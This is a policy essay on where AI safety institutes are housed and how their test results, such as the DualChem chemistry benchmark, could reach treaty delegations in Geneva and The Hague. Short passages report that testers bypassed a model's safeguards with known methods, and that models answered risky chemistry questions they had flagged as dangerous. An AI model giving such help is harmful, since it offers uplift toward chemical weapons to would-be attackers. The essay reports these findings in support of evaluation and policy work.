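# Why AI safety institutes sit in science and commerce ministries, and what reaches arms-control delegations

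## AI safety institutes and the weapons treaties

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and other governments, including France's and Japan's, have since set up their own. In some tests, staff try to find out whether a model would help somebody make a weapon, for instance by growing a dangerous pathogen or producing a nerve agent. States have had treaties about such weapons for half a century, and the people who negotiate under those treaties are mostly diplomats.

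The two groups of officials usually work for different ministers. The British testers belong to the science department and the American ones to the Department of Commerce, while the Foreign Office and the State Department lead the delegations to treaty meetings. So a diplomat in Geneva who has to say whether AI has made biological weapons easier to build depends on measurements from another ministry, often made for another purpose. It isn't clear whether this separation does harm, since ministries routinely send each other papers, and an institute inside a foreign ministry could still produce results that no negotiator read.

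### What an institute does

Until late 2023, governments knew little about AI companies' models beyond what the companies chose to tell them. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) traces the change to the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the companies present agreed to independent testing of their newest models. Britain launched its institute there, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon followed. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their institutes in a network.

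Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, according to its recruitment material. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. The American body opened as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

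The institutes' core work is testing models, both before and after release. The US center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for both, along with joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Testing before release gives the developer time to add safeguards or hold the model back. Later testing examines the version the public has, and may be the only option for a government that has no agreement with the developer. In April 2026, the US center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In biology and chemistry, the center assesses abilities such as predicting and designing biological molecules, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

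The weapons tests try to measure uplift, which is how much an AI model helps a person do something harmful beyond what that person could do without it. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory planning task with textbooks and a search engine, and 10 succeed. Another 100 attempt it with the model as well, and 25 succeed. The uplift on that task is 15 percentage points. If the first group had also had last year's model, 20 might have succeeded, and the uplift would be only 5 points. A negotiator who hears that a model gives "significant uplift" would therefore need to ask what it was compared with. The figure also depends on who the novices are and on how much of building a real weapon the task captures. Governments have not settled on a method for measuring uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on method that the US center released on 24 November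 2026, is open for public comment until 22 February 2027 ("SI", for super intelligence, is the agency's current term for advanced AI).

Institutes also write guidance and build tools. The US center drafts guidelines on securing AI systems and helps industry write voluntary standards. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use.

Most of this depends on companies' consent. The EU's AI Office, which serves as the EU's institute, has legal powers under the AI Act, but AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, the White House asked the leading American companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access only after 17 days. An institute in that position is presumably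 cautious about sharing a company's results with others, including diplomats.

### What the treaties require

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and has 189 member states. They promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and to help nobody else get them. Article IV also requires them to take whatever measures are needed to prohibit and prevent such weapons at home, and a chatbot able to coach an amateur in making one would probably first become a treaty matter under this article. The treaty forbids everything relevant to it unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit the purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains this rule, which specialists call the general purpose criterion. Because the ban doesn't depend on a fixed list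 of germs, it already covers pathogens that nobody has yet discovered and, by the same logic, any that a scientist designs with AI.

The BWC has no inspectors and no international organisation to carry it out. Years of talks on a binding protocol to strengthen it collapsed in 2001. A four-person support unit in Geneva handles the paperwork, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Members are supposed to file yearly reports on their laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks; as of September 2025, the record was 113 reports out of 189. A state that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

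Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) hold a review conference about every five years, with the next due in 2027, and a three-day meeting each year in between. Since 2023, a working group on strengthening the treaty has also met for up to 15 days of substantive work a year. Its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The working group decides by consensus, so one state can block a text that all the others accept.

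The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 looks similar on paper but works very differently. Members must declare any chemical weapons and related facilities they have had since 1946, and industrial sites that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors then visit the declared sites to check, according to *Fundamental Provisions* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. By August 2025 states had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons and destroyed or converted the declared factories, according to the *Background document prepared by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

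All CWC members meet once a year, and a smaller Executive Council runs the organisation between meetings. The council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, as NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* notes, so a single government cannot block it as one can block the BWC working group. The full conference can suspend a violator's rights and take grave cases to the Security Council. Staffing, though, makes a bigger difference to the flow of technical advice. A delegation in The Hague can put technical questions to the organisation's many chemists. Geneva has four administrators, so delegations there have to bring their knowledge of AI and biology from home or get it from outside experts.

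The central nuclear agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191 members. Under its bargain, states without nuclear weapons agree not to get them, the five recognised nuclear powers commit to disarm, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna inspects nuclear material in the states without weapons to check that none of it goes into bombs, but nobody inspects whether the nuclear powers are disarming. NPT members hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in between. The latest conference ran for four weeks in New York in April and May 2026, and diplomats from 130 states failed to agree on an eight-page document, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement.

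Two other nuclear treaties come up often. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear test explosions. Its worldwide sensor network works, but the treaty has never entered into force, so its on-site inspection provisions remain unused. New START capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia and let each side inspect the other's bases. It expired in February 2026.

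AI safety institutes' testing covers the subjects of some of these treaties better than others. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks but does not mention nuclear weapons. The testing most closely matches the BWC, which has the least institutional machinery of these treaties. Khotcholava (2026), writing for the UN's own institute in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures under the treaty have to cover risks that AI enables.

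### Delegations and their briefs

A delegation is the group of officials and advisers who represent a state at a treaty meeting. An ambassador usually speaks for it. For example, Oman's ambassador to the Netherlands, who is also its permanent representative to the OPCW, read out a joint statement by 23 countries at the CWC conference in The Hague in November 2025, according to the Omani Foreign Ministry's *Oman in joint statement on chemical weapons* (2025).

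An ambassador's brief determines what he or she may say. It contains the agreed national positions, instructions and background papers that a delegation takes to a meeting, after the departments concerned have approved them. An institute's findings can reach Geneva in the brief without any of its staff going there. They can also be left out if the official drafting the background paper on AI does not know they exist or is not allowed to read them.

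### What "placement" runs together

The question of where an institute belongs combines at least four separate questions, which can have different answers. People who argue about it tend to focus on the host ministry, the department that employs, funds and directs the institute.

Britain's science department employs the staff of its AI safety institute, and the Commerce Department employs their American counterparts. The choice of employer determines pay, hiring rules, the career an evaluator can expect, and which department's budget suffers in a bad year.

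An institute's tasks can come from outside the department that houses it. A tasking is a formal instruction from a president, minister or law that gives an institute a job to do. CAISI received seventeen under President Trump's AI Action Plan, in areas that NIST lists as security research, national security evaluations, analysis of global competition, measurement science, coordination between agencies and voluntary standards. The White House set much of the staff's work, but they remained Commerce employees. Departments can also share work through a joint body, a task force or unit in which several of them take part without changing who employs the staff. AISI stayed in the same department when Britain renamed it in February 2025, but the government announced a team on criminal misuse of AI that would work jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry, as its *Tackling AI security risks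 to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* sets out.

Access to secret information depends at least as much on security clearances and secure rooms as on which ministry houses an institute. Evaluators may need intelligence about real weapons programmes to know which questions to ask a model, and an accurate answer may be too dangerous to publish. The US center's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, but it also works with the intelligence agencies. Secrecy also makes findings harder to use in diplomacy, since a delegation can't easily cite a classified finding in a meeting with Russian and Iranian delegates.

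For treaty purposes, the most important question is probably who receives the results. NIST says the center coordinates with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. It does not name the State Department. The list is open-ended, so diplomats may still receive results, but it gives no sign of a regular route to them. In Britain, AISI's directors wrote directly to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026), which shows that a unit of the science department can get a hearing at the highest level of government.

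Moving an institute to another ministry changes who employs its evaluators, but may not change what reaches arms-control delegations. Evaluators who moved to a defence ministry would probably see more classified information, but could find it harder to share their conclusions with diplomats. Evaluators who stayed in a commerce ministry could, within a month, start sending the foreign ministry a paper before every BWC meeting if they were told to.

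### Three views

Some people would keep the institute civilian. Companies share unreleased models with it voluntarily, industry scientists are more willing to join a technical agency than a security service, and experts from other countries can work with it openly. They think moving the institute would put this access and trust at risk, and that these matter more than being close to diplomats.

Others would move the weapons work to the defence and energy departments, their laboratories and the intelligence agencies, which already handle weapons. These bodies have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's advice would work, and they have advised arms-control delegations for decades. Proponents argue that any test results that shape a country's position should come from the people its negotiators already consult.

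The last view is that governments should leave the institute where it is and build a formal channel from it to the diplomats, rather than argue over which ministry hosts it. The institute would have a standing duty to contribute to briefs and a seat on the delegation when the agenda requires one, and both sides would have named contacts.

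## How a treaty delegation gets its brief

Each of the three views depends on how diplomats learn what they are supposed to say. The last step, the statement itself, is easy to observe because delegations publish many of them. When the OPCW's Executive Council reached an item on emerging technology at its 110th session, the US ambassador, Shampaine, gave a statement of fewer than 200 words, *Emerging Technology*. Shampaine praised the expert group studying AI for the organisation, hoped that AI could remain "an apolitical, technical topic" there, and offered American technical expertise. Shampaine also mentioned AI's benefits for carrying out the treaty, but did not address whether AI helps people make chemical weapons.

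Most of the work behind such a statement happens out of public view. Laws, old directives and testimony to Congress document part of it, and one has to infer the rest from how ministries normally work.

### From the agenda to the instructions

The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* gives the Secretary of State, under the president's direction, primary responsibility for preparing and managing American participation in all arms-control negotiations and in the bodies that carry out existing treaties. Another section of the Code requires the Secretary to be able to provide the scientific and technological information that realistic arms-control policy needs. The State Department is therefore legally responsible if a delegation arrives in The Hague knowing nothing about AI, whichever department tests the models.

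Work on a brief starts when the agenda arrives. An officer in the State Department's arms-control bureau presumably takes each item, checks what the United States said last time, and drafts a position with some background. If the item concerns AI, the officer has to decide whom to ask. A short, general position like the one in The Hague may need no outside help.

The fullest public account of what happens next is the Commerce Department's *Policy Governing the Selection of United States Delegations to Multilateral International Conferences* (1976), which is still on the department's website. It adopts the State Department's rules on delegations, which let all interested agencies contribute to position papers and instructions, comment on them or clear them before the delegation leaves Washington. An agency clears a paper by agreeing that the delegation may use it, so it can hold up a sentence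 it dislikes by withholding clearance.

Most agencies contribute only this paperwork. The State Department alone decides who joins a delegation, and each delegate has to be indispensable to the meeting. Writing part of the brief or offering to pay the fare doesn't entitle an agency to a seat, and neither does the importance of the agenda.

NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, so the directive covers the US center's staff. A scientist there who had measured what AI models can do in chemistry would ordinarily take part by commenting on a paper. The State Department may have relaxed its practice since 1976, and a head of delegation who wants an AI specialist in the room can presumably get one. But guaranteeing the center a seat would go against a policy that the State Department wrote to keep delegations small. Moving the center to the Pentagon wouldn't avoid the policy, which applied to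 every agency.

For the chemical and biological treaties, the list of interested agencies is long. According to a description archived in 2008, the State Department office for these weapons was to coordinate with the White House, the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Agriculture. These agencies look for different things in a draft:

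- Treaty management at the Pentagon belongs to a deputy assistant secretary, whose office, according to the Pentagon's *Threat Reduction and Arms Control*, also oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and develops ways to counter weapons of mass destruction. Its staff would presumably object to wording that might restrict research on defences or open military sites to foreigners.
- The Department of Energy owns the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it matters most for nuclear treaties. The laboratories also employ chemists, biologists and AI researchers.
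- The health department knows about outbreaks, dangerous pathogens and laboratory safety. That makes it important for the BWC, where a rule meant for weapons could easily get in the way of ordinary medical research.

Clearance can be laborious even within one department. The State Department OIG's *ISP-I-14-19-09* describes how the inspector general recommended that two of the department's bureaus write a joint policy paper on their BWC activities and have it cleared at the deputy assistant secretary level. The department did so. If two bureaus in the same department needed an inspector to prompt them, a laboratory in another department can't count on being asked.

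When departments disagree, the dispute goes to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee for foreign and defence policy, which has its own White House staff. Officials from the departments meet first, then the deputy heads, then the heads, and the president decides whatever is left. Congress repealed the arms-control law's section on coordinating agencies and resolving policy differences, effective April 1999, so the process now depends largely on how each president runs the NSC. A dispute over a sentence about an AI test would hardly ever reach the top levels. Officials who disagree about the sentence can make it vaguer or remove it without anyone outside government knowing.

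The State Department then sends the delegation its instructions. The department's *Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 5* (1995) required instructions to the US mission to the United Nations to be approved by one of the department's principals or by its bureau for international organisations. The OPCW is independent of the UN, so this rule doesn't establish who approves instructions to the delegation in The Hague. The arms-control bureau seems most likely.

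Some delegates may already work where the meeting is held. The 1976 policy favours officials posted nearby, which saves the cost of sending someone from Washington, and the United States keeps a permanent mission to the OPCW in The Hague. The written brief then matters more, because an ambassador who has been there for two years is unlikely to have met anyone from the US center.

### The State Department's offices since 2025

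The Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security supervises the officials who write these briefs. According to the State Department's *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security*, archived in 2019, the under secretary oversees the negotiation, implementation and verification of arms-control agreements and advises the president and the Secretary of State. Thomas DiNanno has held the post since October 2025. He led US delegations to the OPCW in an earlier job, according to the Lennart Meri Conference's *Thomas G. DiNanno* (2026), and so has received a brief himself.

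In July 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganised the offices under this post. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told the Senate that the number of bureaus had grown from three to five, even though two of the old ones had merged. The bureau for arms control, deterrence and stability and the bureau for international security and nonproliferation became the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, which works on both the CWC and the BWC. The merger put treaty negotiators together with the people who work on verification, as Representative Keith Self noted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Europe Subcommittee Chairman Self Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* (2026).

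Opinions differ on whether the merger weakened the department. The Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* reports that current and former officials expected it to leave fewer senior people, with less time for each treaty, and feared that staff cuts and retirements would reduce the number of specialists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) was less worried, arguing that funding and support for the staff would matter much more than the number of bureaus. Both of the old bureaus had offices that dealt with aspects of biological weapons, and officials struggled to explain the dividing line to foreigners. The effect on AI findings is probably mixed. The US center now has one obvious bureau to write to about either treaty, but that bureau may have fewer people who can judge the findings.

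The reorganisation also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats. DiNanno testified that it leads the State Department's work on national security threats from AI and in cyberspace, outer space and under the sea. The bureau has five divisions, covering cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space and threat assessment, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. None of the divisions has chemical or biological weapons in its name, though the disruptive technology division could well work on them.

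Mahmood thinks the bureau has talented staff but too little influence over other agencies, and estimates that it is smaller than a predecessor for which the department once requested 80 employees and $20.8 million. As of March 2026 no statute authorised the bureau, so a later Secretary could close it. A September 2025 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 5247*, would write the Under Secretary's duties into law and lists emerging threats alongside arms control.

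A finding about AI and chemical weapons therefore concerns two bureaus, one that knows the treaty and one that follows AI. Both report to DiNanno, so getting them to cooperate should be easier than if they were in separate departments. The arms-control bureau also has its own reason to learn about AI. President Trump called in September 2025 for stronger enforcement of the BWC, and DiNanno testified that the bureau was trying to put the president's idea of an AI verification system for the treaty into practice in the "very near term". But that project needs people who know whether AI can detect cheating, while the US center's weapons tests address whether AI can help somebody cheat, and an official could know a lot about one question and little about the other.

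### Britain's joint unit

In Britain the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office leads on treaties, but it shares much of the policy work with the Ministry of Defence in a joint unit, the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre. The unit is based in the defence ministry and includes officials from civilian departments. Someone there drafting a position on chemical weapons can get comments from a diplomat and a defence official without waiting for a formal exchange between ministries.

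Much of the technical advice comes from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), an agency of the Ministry of Defence whose chemists and biologists work at Porton Down in Wiltshire. Dstl scientists help with background papers and travel with delegations as advisers. AISI also works with Dstl, so AISI's findings could get into a brief through scientists the diplomats already consult.

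Britain doesn't seem to have published anything as explicit as the American directive on who comments and who travels. Departments that can't agree would normally turn to the national security staff in the Cabinet Office, and then to ministers. Instructions presumably go from the Foreign Office to the ambassador in The Hague, who also represents Britain at the OPCW, or to the disarmament mission in Geneva.

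The British arrangement brought diplomats and defence officials together without moving either group to the other's ministry, which is relevant to the argument about where institutes belong. It required a shared office and presumably some agreement about who made the final decisions. The AI testers could in principle join such a unit on the same terms, by sending one or two people.

### Commerce departments already do treaty work

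The Commerce Department has worked on the CWC for more than 25 years. Its Bureau of Industry and Security collects the declarations that American chemical plants must make under the treaty, and its staff prepare the plants for OPCW inspections and accompany the inspectors. The bureau, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, issued its *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* after the United States ratified the treaty in 1997. The regulations list a Treaty Compliance Division as the contact for companies.

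Another of its offices handles the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Office of Nonproliferation and Foreign Policy Controls*. The office also covers the equivalent groups for nuclear goods and missiles.

The State Department handles the diplomacy, while the Commerce Department deals with the factories. Every CWC member has to name a national authority as its point of contact with the OPCW, and the State Department's Office of Chemical and Biological Weapons Affairs filled that role for the United States in 2021.

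Britain's national authority for the treaty is also in a civilian ministry, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. That department took over the role in February 2023, when the government broke up its old business department. The same reshuffle created the science department that houses AISI. If Britain had founded its institute a year earlier, the AI testers and the chemical treaty officials might have worked in the same ministry.

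So a commerce or energy ministry can do arms-control work for decades without anyone finding it odd. Unlike the AI institutes, however, these offices have a legal duty connected to a treaty. The CWC requires declarations and national laws require companies to supply the information, so someone has to collect it and pass it on by a deadline. No treaty requires a government to report what AI models can do in chemistry.

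Sharing a department may not help much either. The Bureau of Industry and Security and NIST have separate leaders and don't need each other for their daily work. When the State Department asks the Commerce Department to clear a paper on the CWC, the request most likely goes to the bureau, whose staff know the treaty. Unless someone there forwards it to NIST, the department can approve a paragraph about AI that its own AI testers haven't read.

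### DualChem's path to The Hague

DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI published on 28 October 2026, is a good test of the whole chain. A benchmark is in effect a standard exam for AI models. This one is the first from a research agreement that Scale signed in February 2025 with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Scale's head of policy said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

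*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions written by chemists and checked by reviewers with doctorates. Experts from the US center and elsewhere in government helped decide what the questions should cover. The questions concern laboratory work, such as designing, making and purifying molecules, and could come from an honest researcher or someone with bad intentions. Scale withheld them from AI developers because a model trained on the questions could score well without being more capable.

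About 30 models took it, answering roughly 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored around 32% by themselves and 48% with an AI model's help. The models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose but still gave a substantive answer. Whether a model identified the risk had little to do with whether it refused. Models also judged the severity of the risk poorly, agreeing only weakly with human experts.

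A diplomat would need some help interpreting the 16 points. Scale's announcement gives no details of what the participants could consult when they worked without AI, so the comparison is hard to judge. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice gets, but the participants had chemistry degrees, so the result is weak evidence about complete amateurs. DualChem is decent evidence that current models give trained people useful help with chemistry and that the models' refusals are unreliable, but it doesn't show how many more people could make a chemical weapon.

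The OPCW still has reason to be interested. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, on the commentary blog osint4cbrne, criticizes AI testers for measuring biological risks and assuming that chemistry is close enough. DualChem's results would have to pass through most of the following steps before the American delegation could use them.

| Step | What is on record | Status for DualChem |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI shares the results with the US center | The research agreement and joint work on the benchmark | Documented |
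| The center turns the scores into an assessment for other agencies | Its task of evaluating chemical and biological risks | Inferred |
| The assessment reaches the State Department | The center's published list of partner agencies, which does not name State | Inferred |
| The Bureau of Emerging Threats and the arms-control bureau compare notes | Their separate duties for AI and for the CWC | Inferred |
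| The arms-control bureau puts the finding in a draft brief | The Secretary of State's legal duty to prepare for meetings | Inferred |
| Other departments clear the draft | The 1976 policy on delegations | Step documented, use of DualChem inferred |
| The State Department instructs its mission in The Hague | General practice | Inferred |
| The ambassador uses the finding in a statement | Shampaine's earlier statement on AI | Inferred |

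The chain looks weakest near its beginning. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That seems right, but in March 2026 the center had only 20 to 30 full-time staff, by Mahmood's count, and already had trouble keeping up with requests from other agencies. A paper for the State Department, which may never have asked for one, would have to compete with those requests. There was also little time to write an assessment and get several departments to clear it, because CWC members usually hold their annual conference in late November, about four weeks after DualChem came out.

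Even a well-informed State Department might decide to leave DualChem out. The US approach in The Hague has been to keep discussion of AI technical and talk about its benefits, and a figure showing that AI models help people with risky chemistry could start the kind of political argument Shampaine warned against. But the ambassador has offered expertise, so the center's scientists could explain the benchmark to the OPCW's own technical experts as a contribution to their work. Fewer departments would then have to agree on a US position on it.

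There is also a much shorter route, since Scale's summary is public and anyone in the US mission can read it. The summary might well shape what a diplomat says in informal conversation. But an ambassador who cited it in a formal statement would be quoting a company's announcement about its own product, and a sceptical delegate could reasonably ask whether the American government agrees with it.

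## The case for a science or commerce ministry

Somebody has to get access to a model and test it before a diplomat can use the result. People who want the institutes to stay in civilian ministries mostly start from this practical problem. They argue that companies trust a body that neither spies nor prosecutes. They also cite advantages in recruitment and foreign cooperation, and think that designing a good test is a job for scientists and that a civilian body can publish more of its results.

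### What the founders said

Within days of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department announced that NIST would lead a new AI safety institute. In the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the institute would build on NIST's "long history of developing standards". NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said it would bring industry, civil society and government agencies together. Neither compared NIST with any other agency that could have housed the institute.

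Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, gave a fuller explanation in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Kelly argued that so much about AI models was unknown that research, testing and guidance had to inform one another, and that NIST had a long record of doing fundamental science alongside practical guidance. Kelly also said the field was changing too fast for fixed rules, which was why the institute was "not a regulatory organization."

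Before the institute opened, Biden's order had split the weapons work between NIST, a civilian science agency, and the Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear laboratories. Under the order, NIST was to write guidance on evaluating AI for cyber and biological harms, and the Department of Energy was to develop tools for judging whether a model's outputs could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

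Britain's institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government had announced earlier in 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) explains that companies tested their own models to no common standard, that outsiders couldn't verify the results, and that government testers would be free of commercial pressure. Donelan, then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee in a letter (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023) that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge and could get private firms into legal trouble.

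These are good reasons for a government to test AI, but none of them favours the science department over another ministry. The need for sensitive knowledge would, if anything, favour the Ministry of Defence. The science department seems to have got the institute mainly because it already had the taskforce.

### The options in April 2024

Five months later, four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, compared possible homes for a more powerful body. Their letter to Senate colleagues, published by Senator Reed's office (2024), proposed that developers of the largest models notify an overseer before training and get a licence before release. The overseer would consider only whether a model had adequate safeguards against four risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear. The senators listed four options:

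- A new committee of several departments could draw on each one's specialists, as the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies does.
- The Commerce Department could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, its export-control agency.
- The Department of Energy had experience with powerful computers, oversaw the national laboratories and was used to handling classified information.
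- A new agency could take on risks that didn't fit any existing department.

The State Department and the Pentagon weren't on the list, although the senators cited warnings about AI from both. One footnote refers to a State Department advisory board's report on AI and arms control, so the senators evidently knew of the connection, but they didn't treat it as a reason to house the overseer with the diplomats. Wherever the overseer was housed, they wanted it to combine AI scientists with weapons specialists, who could come on loan from other agencies.

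In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan chose the Commerce Department to house the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office proposed in their bill, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Hassan's office. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Defenders of the Commerce Department usually emphasise that companies cooperate with it willingly, but that would have mattered much less to the proposed office, which would have had legal powers.

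### Getting hold of the models

An institute without such powers depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily, as the UK government acknowledged in the founding paper for its institute. The government also hoped the institute could be a "trusted intermediary" between AI companies, because competition law and worries about trade secrets limit what they tell one another. Companies would presumably share less if they thought they could be fined for a bad test result.

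The early record supports this. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Industry groups representing those two companies, Meta, Microsoft and dozens of others then lobbied Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Republican Senator Ted Budd called NIST's experts a "trusted resource" for AI companies in a June 2026 letter published by his office. The same week, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

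The claim that companies would avoid working with intelligence agencies has less support. The founders stressed that their institutes weren't regulators. The argument about intelligence agencies became prominent only in 2026, when some officials wanted those agencies to do more of the testing. Defense One (2026) reported that by then the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and hacks foreign networks, was already testing Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from full public release. At least one leading developer was therefore willing to work with an intelligence agency.

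Mythos may be a special case because the main worry about it was hacking, which the NSA understands very well. A company might see less reason to give the NSA a model for chemistry tests. CNN reported that much of the industry preferred the Commerce Department's center as its main contact, and that some people thought the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate testing. Those rules seem a more solid reason to prefer the center than a general fear of spies. Companies prefer the civilian center because it has the staff and the agreements and is easier to deal with, but they would probably accept another host if they had to.

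Another objection is that a company can withdraw voluntary access at any time. *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (Sridhar, 2024) argues that institutes without binding powers can't provide meaningful scrutiny, because companies decide for themselves whether to follow their standards. AISI's 17-day loss of access in September 2026 shows that a foreign government can also interrupt access.

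It's hard to see how moving AISI to the Ministry of Defence would have prevented this. A legal right to test models might have helped, but a civilian body can have one too, as the EU's AI Office does. Legal powers can also disappear. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security was drafting rules, based on Biden's order, that would have required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the center's voluntary testing continued.

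### Measuring and publishing

Since 2017, NIST has evaluated face-recognition programs that developers submit voluntarily, ranking them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that an institute at NIST could do the same for general-purpose models, so that buyers could compare them.

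NIST's face recognition testing is a good precedent for voluntary testing, but a poor one for testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. NIST can score face recognition software because it already knows whether two photographs show the same person, but it can't make a nerve agent to find out whether a model's instructions would work.

Supporters of civilian placement generally accept that the testers need outside weapons expertise. Kelly told CSIS that the institute drew on defence and intelligence agencies for cyber expertise, and on the energy, health and homeland security departments for biology. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that costed the center's work in 2026, expects the center to develop weapons-related tests jointly with departments such as Energy. The supporters' view requires that designing a fair experiment is a separate skill from knowing about weapons,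 and that an institute can borrow the weapons knowledge. This is plausible for studies of uplift, where the result depends heavily on the comparison group, but borrowing the knowledge also requires the weapons laboratories to have time to help.

A civilian institute can also publish its findings. In November 2024 the US institute published its tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. The model had improved in every area of ability tested, and the testers got past its safeguards with publicly known methods. Scientists anywhere could read the results and challenge them. Budd similarly argued in 2026 that open findings help other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

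However, Budd was writing because of reports that the White House had told the center to stop publishing, so being in a civilian ministry evidently doesn't guarantee openness. Still, a senator protested when NIST reportedly stopped publishing. A similar protest about the NSA is hard to imagine, because nobody expects it to publish much.

### Hiring

Kelly was proud of the institute's recruits, who included Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback. Many such people could earn far more at a company. Defenders argue that months of security vetting would deter some of them and that strict citizenship rules could exclude others. That is probably right, but the argument doesn't appear in the founding documents, and later proposals to strengthen the center mostly concern money.

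The Institute for Progress estimated that the center had about $15 million for 2026 and would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it. The Institute assumed a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee and thought senior researchers would need to be paid more than the normal federal maximum. A well-funded weapons laboratory might therefore recruit better than a poorly funded civilian institute, even with the vetting.

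Vetting is also likely to return as the tests become more sensitive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the center within the Commerce Department and giving it a computing facility secure against foreign governments. Some tests there would involve the inner workings of companies' models or data on the design of nuclear weapons, and the people running them would surely need clearances. The rest of the staff might not, so the institute could keep its hiring advantage by confining secret work to a small, separate group.

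### Promoting the industry and testing it

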